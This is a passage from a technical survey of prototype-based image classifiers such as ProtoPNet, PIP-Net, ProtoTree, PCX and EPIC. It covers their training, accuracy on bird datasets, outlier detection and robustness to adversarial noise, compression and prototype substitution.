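Chong and colleagues judged the explanations using a version of the deletion test that disturbs regions of the image, starting with the most relevant ones in the LRP heatmap. The third design had the best heatmaps and the highest accuracy, but it was the worst of the three at detecting flowers and altered colours. The first had worse heatmaps than the original network, probably because averaging discards positional information. Averaging preserves the overall colours, which may be why this design detected altered colours. It was worse at detecting strokes, which cover only part of the image.

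The ranking of the three designs varied between tests. On photographs of cars with altered colours, the third design had the highest AUC, at 93.1 per cent, although its classification accuracy was about ten points below that of the other two. The number of prototypes averaged could matter even more than the design. For tissue images with altered colours, the first design had an AUC of 35.8 per cent with the 20 closest prototypes and 82.0 per cent with all 40. A developer would need examples of the expected outliers to choose between these settings, and a different setting might work better for an unexpected kind of outlier. Heatmap quality is therefore a poor guide to which network will give the most useful warnings.

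### PIP-Net's ability to abstain

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed PIP-Net, a classifier built on part prototypes, to recognise unfamiliar images without a separate detector. Each prototype found in an image can only add to a class score. If the network finds none, all the scores stay close to zero, and it can abstain instead of choosing a class.

Using scores to flag unusual images works only if the scores are not rescaled. Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which can make weak evidence look stronger. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 become probabilities of 0.26, 0.45 and 0.29. PIP-Net converts its scores this way only during training.

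Nauta and colleagues trained three versions of PIP-Net, one each on pets, birds and cars, and gave each class its own threshold, chosen to accept 95 per cent of the ordinary images. They then tested each version on the other two datasets. The pet version accepted 12.9 per cent of the birds but only 0.9 per cent of the cars. The bird and car versions accepted between 1.1 and 8.1 per cent of the images from the other datasets.

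*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports a failure to reproduce this performance. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net on two medical tasks, telling benign from malignant skin lesions and normal from abnormal bone X-rays, and then tested it on bird images from CUB-200. On average, the networks accepted about 65 per cent of the bird images as ordinary medical images, even with thresholds more favourable than the one Nauta and colleagues had proposed. The networks also never abstained in the intended way.

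This result doesn't show that the original figures were wrong, because the training data were different. Nauta and colleagues used photographs of 37 to 200 kinds of animal or car, while the medical tasks had two classes each. A network that only has to separate benign from malignant lesions may learn part prototypes for general colours and textures, which feathers could also match. Baniecki and Biecek did not test this explanation, and mention the result only briefly in a study of deliberate attacks. The result is still strong evidence against relying on PIP-Net's design alone to reject images unlike its training data. Anyone who wants to use PIP-Net in a hospital would have to measure how often it abstains on that hospital's own data.

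### Floods and cars photographed from drones

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) have since applied PCX beyond classification. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, they use it on two networks that analyse drone photographs of a flood in the Ahr valley in Germany. PIDNet marks which pixels show flood water, a task called segmentation, and YOLOv6 draws boxes around cars.

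The calculation is largely the same as for a classifier, but LRP starts from the score of a marked area or a box instead of a class score. PIDNet needed one new rule, because some of its layers multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes elsewhere. For example, a signal of 10 multiplied by a gate of 0.3 gives an output of 3. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance of that output to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that the smaller output already reflects the gate's effect. The explanation therefore can't show what determined the gate's value.

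The relevances were checked with a deletion test on 100 validation images, which removed channels in order of relevance, and a second test that added channels in that order. The basic LRP rule, plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave the best scores, while ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than a random order. For PIDNet, the test covered only the last four convolutional layers, because it is unclear how to compare channels across the three parallel branches before them.

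With four prototypes, the car detector's usual strategies were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. Heydari and colleagues took these from one of the network's earliest layers. Channels there tend to respond to simple features, which may be why the first three strategies differ mainly in colour. With ten prototypes, PIDNet's strategies included flooded plains, flooded streets and long, narrow floods.

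The blurry cars made up 11 per cent of the training examples. Their concept relevance vector had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average for all cars, almost exactly the reverse of the usual pattern, possibly because the network had low confidence in these detections. LRP relevances add up to the detection's score, so when the score is negative, channels that usually count towards "car" can appear to count against it. If so, a low confidence score would have identified many of the same detections. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users whenever a new detection is closest to the blurry-car prototype, which would catch a kind of blurred image that a likelihood threshold might accept.

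One example of an outlier is a roof window that the network mistook for a white car. The nearest prototype was a white car, but a concept for the side windows of white vehicles was much more relevant than usual, so PCX flagged the detection. This difference from the prototype explains the mistake well. The network had found something like a car window and relied on it too heavily.

A single example can't show how useful the warnings would be to an emergency team. The car detector made many mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cars found, was 0.571 out of 1. Heydari and colleagues could have used their 179 labelled validation images to count how many wrong and how many correct detections PCX flagged, but they did not report these numbers.

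## ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that decides by similarity to training patches

ProtoPNet has prototypes built into the classifier, whereas PCX adds them to a classifier that already works without them. ProtoPNet scores each class by comparing a photograph with stored patches of training photographs, and the same comparison serves as the explanation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet for the 200 bird species of CUB-200, and most later classifiers with part prototypes modify its design.

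### From a photograph to a class score

ProtoPNet adds two layers after the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-16. Together, these layers turn a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 latent grid. Each position in the grid holds a latent patch, which is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, one per channel. A part prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 on CUB-200.

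The network compares each prototype with all 49 latent patches. The squared distance *d*² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and the similarity is

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The very small constant *ε* keeps the similarity finite when the two lists are identical. Only the highest of each prototype's 49 similarities counts, so a wing prototype can match a wing anywhere in the photograph. Each class score is a weighted sum of these highest similarities.

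Suppose two sparrow species have two prototypes each instead of ten. With *ε* close to zero, a squared distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of log(1.5/0.5), or about 1.10, and a squared distance of 4 gives log(5/4), or about 0.22.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 4 | 0.22 |
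| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 1 | 0.69 |

If each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1, the clay-coloured sparrow scores 2.71 and Brewer's sparrow 0.92. These scores convert to probabilities of 86 and 14 per cent.

The similarity rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. For a real photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of that species and 1.447 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. These correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. One nearly exact match can therefore outweigh three matches like the first in the table.

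To display a prototype, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the training photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest values.

### Three stages of training

The first stage adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the objective contains a cluster loss and a separation loss:

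$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\,\in\,\text{own class}}\;\min_{z}\,\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\,\notin\,\text{own class}}\;\min_{z}\,\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is a prototype and *z* ranges over the latent patches of training image *i*. The sparrow in the table would contribute 0.25 to the cluster loss, because the closest prototype from its own species is the wing, and −1 to the separation loss, because the closest prototype from the other species is also a wing. Training lowers both losses, which pulls each image towards some prototype of its own class and away from the prototypes of other classes. A feature that several species share therefore makes a poor prototype, since it matches photographs of the wrong species.

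Before the second stage, projection, each prototype is a point in latent space that may not correspond to any photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its class. The prototype can then be shown as the training patch it came from, so ProtoPNet doesn't need the decoder that the 2018 digit classifier used to draw its prototypes.

The third stage refits the last layer and keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed. It penalises the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own, which moves most of them from −0.5 to about zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning such as "this bird belongs to one species because it does not resemble another". The three stages can repeat several times.

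### What the projection theorem guarantees

Moving the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged. They assumed that every class has the same number of prototypes, *m*′, and that each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1. They also assumed that the image patch nearest to each prototype stays the nearest after the prototype moves.

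The remaining conditions depend on a number *δ* between 0 and 1. If *δ* is 0.5, every prototype of the correct class must start within a squared distance of 0.5 of some patch in the image, and it may move by at most 22 per cent of its distance from that patch. The prototypes of other classes may move by slightly less than 18 per cent of theirs. Projection can then lower the score of the correct class, or raise the score of any other class, by at most

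$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

The prediction stays the same if the two highest class scores are at least 2Δ<sub>max</sub> apart.

These conditions are hard to meet. All ten prototypes of the correct class must match the photograph fairly well, which may not happen if the bird's wing is out of sight. With ten prototypes per class, Δ<sub>max</sub> lies between 6.9 and 8.1 for any *δ*, so the gap between the two scores must be at least 13.9. In the sparrow example, with two prototypes per class, the gap must be at least 2.8 but is 1.8. The limit is also very loose, because Δ<sub>max</sub> for ten prototypes stays above 6.9 even as *δ* approaches zero and the prototypes can barely move.

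The assumption about weights doesn't hold during the first round of training, when the weights between prototypes and other classes are still −0.5. The theorem therefore explains why small movements of the prototypes should do little harm, but the practical test is to measure accuracy after projection. The theorem also covers only predictions, so a prototype can satisfy every condition and still show a patch of sky.

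### The original accuracy on CUB-200

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks trained on the same photographs, cropped to the bird. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
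| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8 per cent but required three times as many prototypes. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets reached 72.7 to 75.7 per cent individually and 80.8 per cent together. These results mattered at the time because they showed that a classifier could base its decisions on prototypes without a large loss of accuracy.

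### Which steps the explanation covers

The case for ProtoPNet is that it computes its class scores from the same similarities it presents as its explanation. Anyone who has the similarities and the weights can reproduce a class score exactly by multiplying each similarity by its weight and adding the results, so the explanation of this last step is faithful by design. A post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap, describes a decision that the network reached without using it. That description may be wrong, so researchers have to test whether it is faithful.

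Elhadri and colleagues list three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, but the third depends on what the network learns.

ProtoPNet does not explain how it turns pixels into latent patches, which takes fifteen convolutional layers in the VGG-16 version. Its explanation shows that two patches are close, but not whether this is because of their colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much each visual characteristic contributed to a match. LucidPPN, a later classifier, separates colour from the other characteristics, but Elhadri and colleagues note that shape and texture remain unexplained. They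 also show a ProtoPNet for house prices whose patches contain so many parts of a neighbourhood that nobody can tell which ones mattered.

Two patches that are close in latent space may not look alike to people, and pixels outside the rectangle may have influenced the match. A match is therefore evidence only of which patch counted and how much it added to the class score.

Chen and colleagues describe a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker with a similarity of 6.5 to a head prototype and 4.4 to a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these add 10.9 to the score. A photograph with similarities of 2.4 and 8.5 would gain the same amount, and ProtoPNet would treat the two alike. Its explanation contains no record of how much heads and wings usually contribute for this species, whereas PCX compares each prediction with such a record, called a prototypical strategy.

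A developer could use the two together by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the contributions of a species' ten prototypes and flagging photographs with an unusual combination.

### ProtoTree shortens the explanation

A list of 2,000 prototypes is too long for anyone to check. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) shortens it by arranging the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one part prototype. Going right means that the part is present, and going left means that it is absent. An image goes right with probability e<sup>−*d*</sup>, where *d* is the distance from the prototype to the nearest latent patch, and left with probability 1 − e<sup>−*d*</sup>. Each leaf, or end point, holds a probability for every species.

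One path in the example tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Suppose the similarities to the chest, wing and stripe prototypes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The image then reaches the leaf at the end of this path with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.65. The final prediction averages the species probabilities of all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one.

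A tree with *h* levels of branching has 2<sup>*h*</sup> − 1 prototypes. After training, the method removes leaves that give all species nearly the same probability, and any branches that have become useless. About 200 prototypes remain for CUB-200. The tree can then switch to sending each image down a single path of about eight decisions without losing accuracy.

In the tree, the absence of a part is useful evidence, whereas Chen and colleagues tried to remove such evidence from ProtoPNet. Using absence helps keep the tree small, but an absent part gives a person no patch to look at. When each image follows a single path, a mistake near the top of the tree also rules out every species on the other branch.

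In a table that Nauta and colleagues published with PIP-Net, ProtoTree reached 82.2 per cent accuracy on CUB-200 and ProtoPNet reached 79.2 per cent. ProtoTree's small number of prototypes had a drawback that PIP-Net was meant to correct.

### PIP-Net and the "sun or dog" problem

Nauta and colleagues illustrate the problem with clip art of two children, who are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A person would expect one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But ProtoPNet and ProtoTree encourage images of the same class to have the same prototypes, so the network may learn a single prototype that matches both. It would then score the picture correctly, but its explanation would be based on a dog looking like the sun.

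PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it learns to classify. The training procedure makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance with different colours, such that a person would still recognise them as the same. At each position of the latent grid, the network divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes. An alignment loss then rewards it for assigning corresponding positions in the two versions to the same prototype:

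$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

Here *H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid, and *z*′ and *z*″ are the assignments in the two versions. If both versions assign a position to two prototypes as (0.9, 0.1), the product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the second version reverses the assignment to (0.1, 0.9), the loss is 1.71. Two identical assignments of (0.5, 0.5) still give a loss of 0.69, so the network also learns to choose one prototype clearly. A second loss requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images. Without it, the network could assign every position to a single prototype.

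A prototype in PIP-Net is a channel rather than a stored vector, and the patches that activate it most illustrate it. The network scores a class by taking each prototype's highest value in the grid, multiplying it by a non-negative weight, and adding up the results. To keep the list of prototypes short, training replaces each class score *o* with log(*o*² + 1). Raising the correct class from 5 to 6 increases this value by only 0.35, whereas lowering a competing class from 1 to 0 reduces it by 0.69. Training therefore gains more from removing irrelevant weights than from enlarging weights that are already high.

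With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, PIP-Net reached 84.3 per cent accuracy on CUB-200. It had about 495 prototypes, and about four supported the predicted species in a typical photograph. More than 99 per cent of the weights were zero. Because the network records only whether a prototype is present, it can't distinguish classes that differ only in how many times a part occurs.

Nauta and colleagues measured purity, or how consistently a prototype matches the same part of a bird, such as the beak. They calculated it from the ten patches that best matched each prototype, using part labels that people had added to the photographs. On test images, purity was 0.14 for ProtoTree, 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.93 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny. ProtoTree's low score suggests that some of its compactness comes from using one prototype for several unrelated things.

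PIP-Net's advantage does not come from the alignment loss alone. With the older ResNet-50, its purity was 0.65. Nauta and colleagues also enlarged ConvNeXt's latent grid from 7 by 7 to 26 by 26 positions, so each position covered a much smaller area. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) returned to the 7 by 7 grid and kept most of the underlying network fixed, and the purity of PIP-Net's prototypes fell to 0.34.

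### Duplicate prototypes and rigid patches

ProtoPNet's objective does not require the ten prototypes of a class to differ. The cluster loss is low as long as one of them matches each image. For the American goldfinch, Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, found five of the ten prototypes on the background and others on nearly identical parts of the wing. A list of ten such prototypes may therefore contain only two or three distinct pieces of evidence.

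The DAPL method inserts an attention layer with ten parts, called heads, between the convolutional layers and the prototypes. Each head produces its own version of the latent grid, and each of a species' ten prototypes belongs to a different head, so the prototypes no longer compete for the same features. Another penalty applies when a prototype responds too strongly outside the bird. Calculating this penalty requires a mask that marks the bird in each training image.

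On CUB-200, DAPL reached 81.7 per cent accuracy with DenseNet-161, compared with 76.1 per cent for ProtoPNet. Prototype diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Much of this increase came from the masks, since diversity was only 0.28 without them. Forbidding nearly all background reduced accuracy. Lin and Wright attribute this to losing useful information at the bird's outline.

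ProtoViT adapts part prototypes to vision transformers. As Baniecki and Biecek describe it, a prototype can consist of up to four small patches instead of one. The network finds the closest match for each patch in the photograph and adds their similarities, which each range from −1 to 1. For example, four patches with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 give 2.6 out of a possible 4. Because the patches match separately, the prototype can follow changes in a part's shape between photographs that a single rectangle can't.

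ProtoViT keeps ProtoPNet's projection step, which Baniecki and Biecek later exploited to give a bird classifier prototypes made from photographs of cars. Janusz and colleagues report that ProtoViT with the transformer DeiT-Small reaches 85.4 per cent accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 86.9 per cent for the ordinary DeiT-Small.

### Prototypes for a network that is already trained

All these classifiers need special training, so they can't explain a network already in use. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) describes a post-hoc alternative. It works on networks that average each channel over the latent grid and then compute the class scores as weighted sums of those averages.

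EPIC multiplies the latent features at each position by an invertible matrix *U*, and multiplies the weights of the last layer by the inverse of *U*. The two changes cancel out. Training adjusts only *U*, with the aim of making each channel respond alone. For the position where channel *k* is most active, EPIC measures purity as

$$\mathrm{purity}=\frac{p_k}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

where *p* is the list of all channel activations at that position. This differs from purity in the PIP-Net study, because it involves no labels for the parts of a bird.

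Suppose a network has two channels with activations of 3 and 4, and their weights for a class are 1 and 2. The class score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11, and the purity of the second channel is 4/5, or 0.8. Rotating the activations to 0 and 5 raises the purity to 1. Multiplying the row of weights by the inverse rotation matrix changes them to −0.4 and 2.2. The class score is still 0 × (−0.4) + 5 × 2.2 = 11.

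The rotation leaves the prediction unchanged but alters the explanation, since the channels contributed 3 and 8 before it and 0 and 11 after it. Every invertible matrix preserves the score, so unchanged predictions aren't evidence that EPIC has found the right way to divide it. The same problem arose with LRP, where many divisions of the score satisfy the conservation law. EPIC chooses the division with the highest purity, which doesn't establish whether its channels correspond to recognisable concepts.

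EPIC illustrates each channel with the five training images that activate it most. To explain a prediction, it shows the channels that contributed most to the class score and marks where in the input they respond. The network never compares the input with these five images. Chen and colleagues anticipated such a method in 2018 and warned that its explanations would not always be faithful, because the prototypes take no part in the computation. The warning applies only partly to EPIC. Each channel's contribution to the score is exact, but the input may activate the channel for a different reason than the five images do. EPIC leaves out channels with negative average activations, so the contributions it shows may not add up to the score.

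Finding these five images requires a dataset, which hospitals and banks may be unable to share. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training images with artificial ones. It uses FLUX.1-schnell, a model that generates images from text, and leaves the generator and the classifier unchanged. It first generates images from class names and finds the name that gives each channel the highest purity. It then alternates between adjusting a rotation, as in EPIC, and adjusting the numerical form of the prompts so that the images isolate each channel better. One penalty keeps the prompts close to their starting points, and another discourages nearly identical images.

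The drawback is that the generator also influences what a prototype looks like. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail to produce concepts it has never learned, so a specialised field would need its own generator. The method also seems less suitable for finding shortcuts in a dataset, because a generator that starts from the word "carton" might never draw the watermark that real training images revealed on the cartons.

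### The 2026 methods and ImageNet

ProtoQuant lies between the two approaches. Janusz and colleagues keep the layers that produce the latent features but replace the last layer, so the predictions can change. They build a codebook of typical latent patches, called codes. During training, they assign every training patch to its most similar code and move each code towards its assigned patches. A new last layer, similar to PIP-Net's, then scores each class by the codes present in the image. A code ends up near the average of many patches, while a ProtoPNet prototype coincides with one real patch after projection, but Janusz and colleagues consider the codes grounded in the training data.

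*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the training instead. It gives each class five channels of its own and trains the whole network in a single stage, without cluster or separation losses. The channels compete at each position, and the network keeps each channel's highest value. It then scales the vector of these values to length 1 and compares it with a fixed vector for each class, in which that class's five channels have equal values and all others are zero. The cosine similarity to a class is 1 if the evidence is spread evenly over its five channels, and 0.45 if it all comes from one of them. OPAL therefore fixes the ideal mix of evidence before training, whereas PCX estimates the usual mix from the data.

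The table compares the methods on ResNet-50, with the ordinary network that each group of researchers used as its baseline.

| Method | CUB-200 | Ordinary network | ImageNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC and ProDG | 78.7% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| ProtoQuant | 82.5% | 84.5% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| OPAL | 80.8% | 72.6% | not tested | not tested |

The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on CUB-200 varies by almost 12 points, depending on how researchers trained it and prepared the images. That is more than the difference between any two of the prototype methods, so comparing accuracies across studies is not very informative. OPAL's gain of 8.2 points is partly due to its weak baseline. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL reached 85.6 per cent, against 84.2 for the ordinary network. ProtoQuant, also with ConvNeXt-Tiny, reached 87.6 per cent, the highest CUB-200 accuracy of the prototype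 methods described here, but its baseline reached 88.4.

EPIC, ProDG and ProtoQuant all work on ImageNet. This is almost guaranteed for EPIC and ProDG, since they leave the predictions unchanged. ProtoQuant's result is more informative because its prototypes take part in the decision. It lost 3.0 points on ResNet-50, 1.3 on ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 on the transformer ViT-B/16. InfoDisent, an earlier method that also replaces the last layer, lost 13 points on ResNet-50. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL only on birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, and Lin and Wright tested DAPL on birds and manipulated face videos.

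Models that are accurate on ImageNet can still have explanations too long to review. EPIC has 2,048 channels on ResNet-50, which means more than 10,000 illustrations. ProtoQuant's rule of thumb is ten codes per class, or 10,000 for ImageNet, and a single prediction can depend on many of them. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most important codes for each bird species, accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 87.8 to 67.2 per cent. It recovered to 86.1 per cent only after further training with the shorter lists, which changed the model.

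## When the model's similarity is not the similarity people see

ProtoPNet's explanations rely on a person to see why two patches match, but nothing in its training ensures that the person will see the right reason. The cluster loss rewards closeness in latent space, regardless of which feature produces it.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, gave early evidence that noise can change which prototype is nearest in the 2018 digit classifier that compares whole images with learned prototypes. In one example, the prototype nearest to a handwritten 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After they added noise designed to disturb these distances, the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and both prototypes of a 2 were further away. The classifier still answered "2". The noise could change each pixel by up to 30 per cent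 of the range from black to white, a change that people can usually see.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet with much subtler changes. They argued that its explanations make sense to people only if the network gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person. One experiment tested whether patches that look different to people could still score high, and the other tested whether patches that look similar to people could score low.

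### Moving a head to the stomach

The first experiment starts with a photograph that ProtoPNet classifies correctly and a prototype that it matches in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. The researchers then look for noise that moves the match somewhere else. If *g* is the prototype's similarity at one position of the latent grid, *S* is the set of positions where it originally matched and *S*′ is the set of target positions, the noise should maximise

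$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S'}g_{ij}-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}g_{ij}$$

The search calculates how this difference responds to each pixel, changes the pixels slightly to increase the difference, and repeats this 40 times. It adds noise only to the relevant patches and changes no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. After the search altered one photograph, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The photograph looked the same to a person, and the predicted species didn't change.

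Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a latent feature is the sum of 10,000 colour values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every value with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowering every other value by 0.03 shifts the feature by 3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts it by about 0.03. The grain in an ordinary photograph is therefore much less likely to change a match than noise calculated to do so.

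Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often the attack worked on 200 correctly classified test photographs. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the model on images with added noise designed to cause mistakes.

| | ResNet-18, ordinary training | ResNet-18, adversarial training | ResNet-34, ordinary training | ResNet-34, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs where the match moved | 99.5% | 34.0% | 93.0% | 27.0% |
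| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 75.8% | 56.3% | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy under noise aimed at the label | 0.0% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

The success rates are per photograph. For each photograph, the researchers attacked the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if any of them moved to any other position. If the five attempts were independent, each would need to succeed only about 65 per cent of the time to produce a rate of 99.5 per cent. The figures therefore don't mean that an attacker could move any chosen prototype to any chosen place.

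The last row shows that the networks' labels have the same weakness as the explanations. With ordinary training, noise of the same size could make the networks misclassify every photograph. Adversarial training made both the labels and the matches more stable, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and roughly three photographs in ten remained vulnerable.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, limit how much a network can amplify pixel changes in its latent space. Their limit *L* means that a pixel change of size *r* causes a latent change of at most *L* × *r*. If no latent change up to *ε* alters the prediction, then no pixel change up to *ε*/*L* does either. With *ε* = 0.5 and *L* = 10, for example, pixel changes up to 0.05 don't alter the prediction.

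To encourage this property, they add random noise to the training images and penalise latent changes that exceed the limit. On handwritten digits, their model kept 52.9 per cent accuracy under an attack that nearly always defeated models without the penalty. But random noise can miss the most damaging direction, as in the sum above, so the method provides no guarantee. They also compared whole images with prototypes and measured only label accuracy, so they did not test whether the same training would keep a head prototype on the head.

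### Compression that changes the best match

The second experiment reverses the problem, using photographs that look alike to people but that ProtoPNet treats as different. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed the training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. They then gave the trained networks compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs.

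In the paper's examples, the prototype that best matched the compressed image was much less similar to the uncompressed one. The scores didn't all fall by the same proportion, and different prototypes ranked highest, so the same bird got a different explanation.

| Network | Training: half the species compressed. Test: same species compressed | Training: half the species compressed. Test: no compression | Training: random compression. Test: same species compressed | Training: random compression. Test: no compression |
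|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The accuracies in the first two columns suggest that the network had learned to use compression as a shortcut for narrowing the choice to half of the species. A network that stayed 80 to 90 per cent accurate on the species it had always seen uncompressed, but got nearly all the others wrong, would have an overall accuracy of 40 to 45 per cent, close to the second column. Someone reading the explanations would see pairs of bird patches but nothing about compression.

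The remedy, shown in the last two columns, was to compress each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species. Compression then no longer predicted the label, and the gap between the two kinds of test image shrank to less than two points. The similarities also became steadier, though some still changed. This works for a shortcut the developer already suspects. A hospital whose scans come from two machines would have to know how the machines' images differ before it could vary that difference in training.

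Because the researchers planted the shortcut, the experiment doesn't measure how compression affects a normally trained classifier. In *ProtoTTA*, Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) tested a normally trained ProtoViT, the bird classifier with prototypes made of several small patches, on damaged test photographs. Its accuracy was 67.7 per cent on JPEG-compressed photographs and 42.8 per cent on out-of-focus ones, compared with the usual figure of about 85 per cent on clean ones. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the prototype similarities had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to those for the clean photographs, but only 54 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. Evidently, the similarities can stay much the same overall while the few that decide between two species change.

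Their method adjusts some of the network's parameters as the damaged photographs arrive. It pushes each prototype of the predicted species towards a clear match or a clear mismatch and skips photographs with no strong match. This raised average accuracy from 51.9 to 60.1 per cent, but accuracy on the compressed photographs rose by only 0.6 points. The adjustment also relies on the predicted species, so a wrong prediction could strengthen the wrong prototypes.

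### Recognising birds by patches of cars

Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes rather than the photographs. They repeated the projection step on trained ProtoViT bird classifiers using car photographs, which replaced each prototype with the closest latent patches from those photographs. They then fine-tuned the classifiers. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 kinds of bird outside the 200 species.

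| Underlying transformer | Original bird prototypes | Patches of unfamiliar birds | Patches of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The two larger models performed almost the same whether the substitutes were birds or cars. Choosing the closest patches did matter. Accuracy was only 68.6 to 77.1 per cent when the researchers assigned car photographs to bird species at random and ran the normal training.

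The classifier can stay accurate after the substitution because its last layer receives only the similarities to the prototypes, not what the prototypes depict, and similarities to any suitable set of reference points can distinguish the classes. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, and the prototypes of two species, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are replaced by the nearest car patches, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A bird of the first species, at (1, 0), had cosine similarities of 1 and 0 to the original prototypes and has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the car patches.

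The first species still has the higher score, but its lead has fallen from 1 to 0.2. Fine-tuning can restore the lead. If the score for the first species becomes 2.86 times the first similarity minus 2.14 times the second, the bird scores 1 again, and a bird of the second species scores 0. The predictions are the same as before, although every prototype in the explanation now shows a car. In a real latent space, which has hundreds of dimensions, the nearest car patches don't preserve all the information, so some accuracy is lost.

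Some of the matches had a visible basis. The classifier paired black wings with black car doors, and blue plumage with blue paintwork. It also matched the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, to a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such interpretations are guesses about what the network has learned, and that people tend to find a resemblance when an explanation prompts them to look for one.

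The substitution requires full access to the model, and it wouldn't work on PIP-Net, which stores no patches. But separate experiments showed that someone who controls a PIP-Net's training can hide a backdoor whose effect on the prediction doesn't appear in the explanation.

### How far the two studies reach

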